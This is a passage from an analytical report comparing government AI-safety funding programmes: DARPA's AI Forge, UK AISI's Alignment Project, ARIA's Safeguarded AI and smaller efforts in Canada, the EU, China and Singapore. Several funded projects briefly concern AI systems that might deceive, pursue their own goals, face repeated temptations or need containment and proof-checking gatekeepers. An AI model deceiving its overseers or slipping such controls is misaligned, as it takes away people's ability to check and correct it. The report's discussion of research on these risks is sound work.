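5. After 12 months, the teams demonstrate their results to the council.

GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors but not the members of the council, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies have a vote. It also describes no step between the award and the demonstration when anyone can stop a project. Because the awards are so short, the council's main power is probably to fund different projects in the next round.

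The limit of one proposal per university gives a small college the same chance to enter as MIT, but it also leaves much of the selection to universities, out of public view. If two teams from one university apply, the programme evaluates only the first valid proposal, so a university that doesn't coordinate its teams is represented by whichever submits first. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead projects, and all foreign participants need approval before the pitch stage. This could slow a one-year project, since the field has so many foreign doctoral students.

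In the first cycle, teams could ask for up to $1.5m, half the advertised maximum. They estimate their cloud computing and model credits separately from that budget. That support could be the most valuable part of the award, although cloud access would still not let researchers study half-trained models.

DARPA expects to make several awards a year. If 100 universities applied and six won, each would have a 6% chance of receiving up to $1.5m, an expected value of at most $90,000. Myers's results suggest that this sum will mostly attract people who already work on closely related topics. The final demonstration also favours techniques that a team can turn into a working tool within a year. Someone trying to prove a general theorem about why models are easy to fool would probably have a better chance of funding elsewhere.

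DARPA revises the challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows the second list, which has nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth thrust called "AI Assurance". One of the thrust's two challenges is to verify scientific results from AI systems that exceed human expertise, which clearly continues a challenge that DARPA had filed under interpretability in June. The other is to keep the evidence for trusting a system up to date as conditions change, which builds on a June challenge filed under control. The new thrust is therefore largely a new heading for existing questions. The June challenges on automated explanations and common robustness benchmarks no longer have their own headings, though some of that work may continue under others.

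Frequent revision helps the agenda keep up with AI progress, but the programme has been slower to start projects than to revise its agenda. DARPA rewrote the list before any project from the first cycle could have produced a result. In August 2026, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The first cycle had closed by the end of that month, but DARPA does not appear to have announced any awards since. If the first projects start in December 2026, they will end nearly two years after the workshop. At the recent rate of progress measured by Epoch AI, the frontier will have advanced about 27 points by then.

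### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a little over £15m. *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025) lists the first partners, including Canadian and British public bodies, Amazon, Anthropic and the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences. Amazon offered up to £5m in cloud computing credits. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute and others joined later, and the fund grew to £27m.

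UK AISI wrote a list of research questions for applicants, who could also propose their own. *Our priority research areas* starts with two goals: to prevent AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and to design systems that don't try. The institute then sorted its more detailed questions by academic discipline, so that an economist could start with a problem in economics. Myers found that scientists need a lot of extra money to move far from their past work. UK AISI tried to reduce how far they would have to move by describing its problems in terms that outsiders already understood, which costs very little.

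The government's grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, described a fast competition. Researchers had six weeks to submit an expression of interest, and UK AISI would shortlist applicants a week later. Each shortlisted applicant would then spend four weeks improving the full proposal with a "research sponsor", and learn the result by 19 November 2025. UK AISI announced the awards in February 2026, three months later than planned.

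The number of applications may explain the delay. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Twenty people reading eight a day would need a working week to read them all once. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals in depth, but the institute had already rejected some 700 applications on much less information. The researchers in the study by Baig and colleagues often disagreed until they had discussed the proposals, so the first stage may have rejected a fair number of good ideas.

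Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1m, with an average of about £450,000. The winners came from eight countries and from fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. UK AISI describes three of the projects:

- **Scientist AI.** LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue goals of its own as little as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive anyone.
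- **The economics of incentives.** Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and colleagues are studying how to design rules for AI systems as economists design rules for auctions. Unlike people, an AI system can be made to forget. A tester could, for instance, offer it the same temptation many times without its knowing about the earlier trials.
- **More predictable training.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Developers cannot easily predict which of many possible models today's optimisers will produce. The new one follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer models.

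The Stanford project will also examine whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance. Developers would want these improvements even if the safety part failed, so this is a clear case of possible capability spillover.

This portfolio contains much more theory than the experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey would recommend. But developers already pay for many practical tests, and they seem unlikely to hire an auction theorist to study AI systems that forget. UK AISI's choices may therefore produce more additional research per pound, but with a higher risk that nobody uses it, because most of these projects, unlike Inspect, have no user waiting for the results.

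The breadth of the portfolio is also mild evidence that corporate partners have not steered the money to their own problems. This evidence is not conclusive, because UK AISI has not published the proposals it rejected.

In February, the UK government said a second round would open in the summer of 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says, without giving a reason, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. An economist who has spent a year learning about alignment may return to economics if there is nothing to apply for next, and the institute would then lose much of what it paid for. The public guidance also does not specify who can end a grant early.

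### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59m programme started in 2024. Its director, David Dalrymple, wanted to keep a powerful AI system in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower systems, such as a controller for an electricity grid. The powerful system would also have to supply a mathematical proof that the controller was safe, and a "gatekeeper" would release the controller only if the proof was valid. Dalrymple hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments to accept powerful AI only on these terms.

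Under the plan, mathematicians and programmers would build the languages and tools for writing and checking proofs, machine-learning researchers would train AI to use them, and other teams would try the results in industry.

ARIA set aside £18m, almost a third of the budget, for the machine-learning part and intended to give all of it to one organisation. Under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the winner had to be a British non-profit with very strong computer security and a board committed to serving humanity. Companies and universities could take part only by creating a separate non-profit. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6m from other funders. They could write up to ten pages on technical questions and up to 40 on how they would run the organisation. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to spend three and a half months preparing.

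ARIA then cancelled the competition. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview from November, Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought companies would soon build most of the abilities he had planned to fund. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

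Not awarding the £18m was the right decision by the test in the earlier worked example, provided that companies really would do the work. Few public funders would have stopped so late, when they had published a deadline and were already paying several teams. An agency that needed a committee's approval might have awarded the money just because it had promised to.

The decision also meant that ARIA never judged applications on which teams had spent months. More importantly, Dalrymple's reasoning that companies would make models better at writing proofs covered only half of what the money was for. The other half was to create an independent, highly secure non-profit with a duty to the public, which companies were not going to do. Britain did not get that organisation, and nobody has shown that it was unnecessary.

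In 2026, ARIA also cancelled a second call for industrial applications. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, companies had made powerful AI openly available, which disproved the assumption that they might hold it back. ARIA let existing projects finish. The team on one of them, led by the start-up HASH, has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and is now building tools with industrial partners.

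Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann sets out a new thesis that moves the £18m into the proof tools, and she admits that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by using AI to build software and machines that people can trust.

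Ammann wants tools for large numbers of AI agents working in parallel. For example, a shared database would accept a new claim only if it came with a valid proof, so one careless agent could not mislead the others. Another part of the work should help people inspect the specifications. Another group will study who gets to decide how much risk a specification should allow.

The tools also have to handle certificates, which are mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a controller reduces the error in a machine's position to 80% of its previous size at every step. If the error is x, its square changes from x² to

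(0.8x)² = 0.64x²

The square of the error shrinks by the same proportion every time, so the error must approach zero from any starting point, which no number of test runs could prove. Nobody could write a suitable formula by hand for a neural network controlling a power grid, so an AI system would have to search for one, and a small, trusted program would check it.

ARIA bet heavily on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. At least nine of the 22 theory projects in its list of Safeguarded AI projects have titles that refer to the field. Ammann hopes category theory will provide a common language for systems that mix software, physics and chance. A committee balancing the interests of different fields would probably not have funded so many of these projects. If the bet fails, much of the programme's theory will interest mainly mathematicians.

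### Eight weeks at a time

The largest new call under the May thesis is for cyber-defence. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) offered £20m to use AI and formal proof to build secure, deployable software. One suggested target is the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely, because a single flaw in it can expose millions of machines. ARIA planned to fund three to six teams of builders at roughly £2.5m to £3.5m each, and one team of attackers at £2m to £3m.

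Work runs in eight-week cycles. A team builds and proves something for six weeks while the attackers watch. The attackers then have a week to break it, and in the last week the team studies their report and proposes the next target, which ARIA must approve. The agency can therefore change a project's direction every cycle, which neither of the other programmes has described doing. ARIA's directors also lead the choice of projects. Outside experts advise, but the director can recommend a proposal the experts like less if she can justify it to colleagues.

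The teams typically have two to four people, and ARIA expects them to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. Over seven cycles that would be up to £1.4m, or 40% to 56% of an award, which is reasonable if agents now do most of the proving. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which ordinary language models produced programs with valid proofs for 82% of tasks in one proof language and 27% in another, and models have improved a great deal since.

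Teams must publish their specifications and proofs but may keep ownership of the software. If they do nothing to deploy or sell it within a year of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require them to release it. Public research often ends as an unused prototype, and this clause gives teams a reason to look for users.

ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects, on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android phones. Even at the bottom of the advertised range, eight awards would cost about £20m, and the call is still open to new teams, so ARIA has presumably found more money or made some smaller awards.

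ARIA's programme originally aimed to make powerful AI safe enough to use. Since its redirection, it has largely used AI to make other software safe. The two aims overlap, because secure software can confine an AI agent or protect a model's weights. But a proof needs an exact specification, and nobody can yet write one for a requirement such as "does not manipulate lonely people", so a funder concerned about that problem would have to support other work.

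| | AI Forge | The Alignment Project | Safeguarded AI's cyber-defence call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the questions | DARPA, after a workshop with companies and government agencies | UK AISI, though applicants may add their own | ARIA requires proof, and teams propose targets |
| Who may apply | US universities, one proposal each | Universities, non-profits and companies in many countries | Any organisation, with most work normally in Britain |
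| Who chooses | A Governing Council | UK AISI, with expert reviewers and a moderation board | ARIA, led by the programme director |
| Award | Up to $1.5m for 12 months in the first cycle | £50,000 to £1m | About £2.5m to £3.5m for 10 to 15 months |
| Who may stop or redirect a project | No published step before the final demonstration | Not stated in the public guidance | ARIA approves a new target every eight weeks |
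| Techniques the design favours | Tools that a team can demonstrate to defence officials within a year | Theory and ideas from other disciplines | Formal verification of software |
| Awards so far | None announced | 60 | Eight |

Howell and colleagues' Air Force study gives some reason to prefer calls that name a problem and leave the method open, as AI Forge does. ARIA's requirement for formal proof is riskier, but the eight-week cycles let ARIA correct a bad choice of target quickly.

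### Canada, the EU, China and Singapore

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50m over five years. Part of the money funds projects that researchers propose through CIFAR, a research organisation, and part funds work that the government directs through its National Research Council. The institute and CIFAR also back the Alignment Project, a British competition. Joining it gives a small institute access to far more applicants and reviewers than it could easily attract alone, but the institute has to accept questions that British officials wrote.

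The European Union pays for most of its research through large programmes that the Commission plans years ahead with member states. Applicants usually have to form groups from several countries, and independent experts score their proposals. One result is ELSA, a network of universities, institutes and companies that began work on safe and secure AI in 2022. This arrangement connects established laboratories well but responds poorly to newly released models.

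The Commission's AI Office has also bought research more directly. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9m of technical help with the AI Act, including tests for weapons risks, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. The sum is small, but of all these arrangements this one comes closest to combining funding with regulation, because the AI Office also enforces the Act. It could put a good test straight into use, and developers would have a reason to care about the result.

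China's National Natural Science Foundation runs a major research plan on explainable and general-purpose AI methods. The plan's title combines a safety goal with a capability goal, so even a complete list of its grants would not show how much China spends on assurance. State-backed institutes also do safety research. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which develops advanced models, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. A laboratory that builds models can test safety techniques on its own models without negotiating for access, but it has the same reasons as a company to put capability first.

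Singapore put S$50m into a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 and made it the country's AI safety institute two years later. In 2025, the government-backed AI Verify Foundation matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 firms that test it. A hospital could learn whether a system summarised its records correctly, and the testing firm learned what hospitals would pay for. The approach is cheap and starts with a customer, but it favours tests of finished products and gives almost no support to research on the underlying models.

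### A prize for understanding AI

Some American legislators would rather pay for results. The U.S. Senate's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), which Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks introduced that December, would require the Department of Homeland Security to run at least one prize competition each for interpretability and adversarial robustness. The first contests would have to start within 270 days of the bill becoming law. It would authorise $10m in total for fiscal 2026 to 2030, about a third of the prize money DARPA advertised for the AI Cyber Challenge.

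Robustness suits a prize fairly well because organisers can hire people to attack the models and count how often the attacks succeed. The bill also calls for models that are robust in at least one high-risk use, so the organisers could choose a specific one, such as cargo screening.

An interpretability prize is much harder to judge. The bill defines interpretability as how accurately people can understand a model's decisions, and directs the department to consider whether a method is broadly applicable, useful in practice and likely to lead to standards. Honest judges could easily disagree on all of these. DARPA's Explainable AI experiments suggest a better way to score entries. The organisers could give each team's explanations to people who had never seen the model, ask them to predict where it would fail on new cases, and award the prize to the team whose readers predicted best. This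 would reward only one kind of understanding, and teams would learn to tailor their explanations to the test, much as happened in TrojAI. It would at least exclude convincing explanations that don't help readers predict the model's failures, though.

With so little money, a prize might be more useful as a second stage, in which teams with grants from AI Forge or the Alignment Project competed on the same hidden test.

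### Early signs of influence

So far, companies have influenced government programmes more clearly than the reverse. ARIA rewrote a £59m programme because frontier developers progressed faster than it expected. There is no sign yet that any of the three programmes has changed what a frontier developer does. This is unsurprising, since the Alignment Project's winners have had less than a year to work and ARIA's cyber-defence teams a few months at most.

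DARPA's HACMS programme, which ended in 2017, is influencing which techniques Britain funds in 2026. In its call, ARIA cites the HACMS helicopter as evidence that formal proof can stop real attackers, and it adopts the programme's practice of hiring professional attackers.

Some evidence also suggests that public funding can attract other money. The Alignment Project's budget grew by £12m after its launch, and almost half of that came from OpenAI. But some of the partners are public bodies, and OpenAI might have given the same sum to safety researchers by another route, so public funding may have attracted anywhere from none to most of the increase.

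The 800 applications show that many researchers will propose alignment work when funding is offered, but not how many would change what they work on. UK AISI could find out cheaply by telephoning the 41 shortlisted applicants it turned down, although the group is too small for precise statistics. They had all developed serious proposals, most with several weeks of help from the institute's staff if the competition ran as planned. If most of them have done the research anyway with other funding, the grants probably added less than they seem to have. If most have gone back to their old subjects, the 60 awards probably made a real difference.

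ARIA's programme may affect developers sooner, though perhaps not in the way ARIA most wants. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train their models on the programme's open tools and examples, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. Models would then get better at writing software that provably works, but they would also become more capable in general, and public money would have funded useful training material for the companies.
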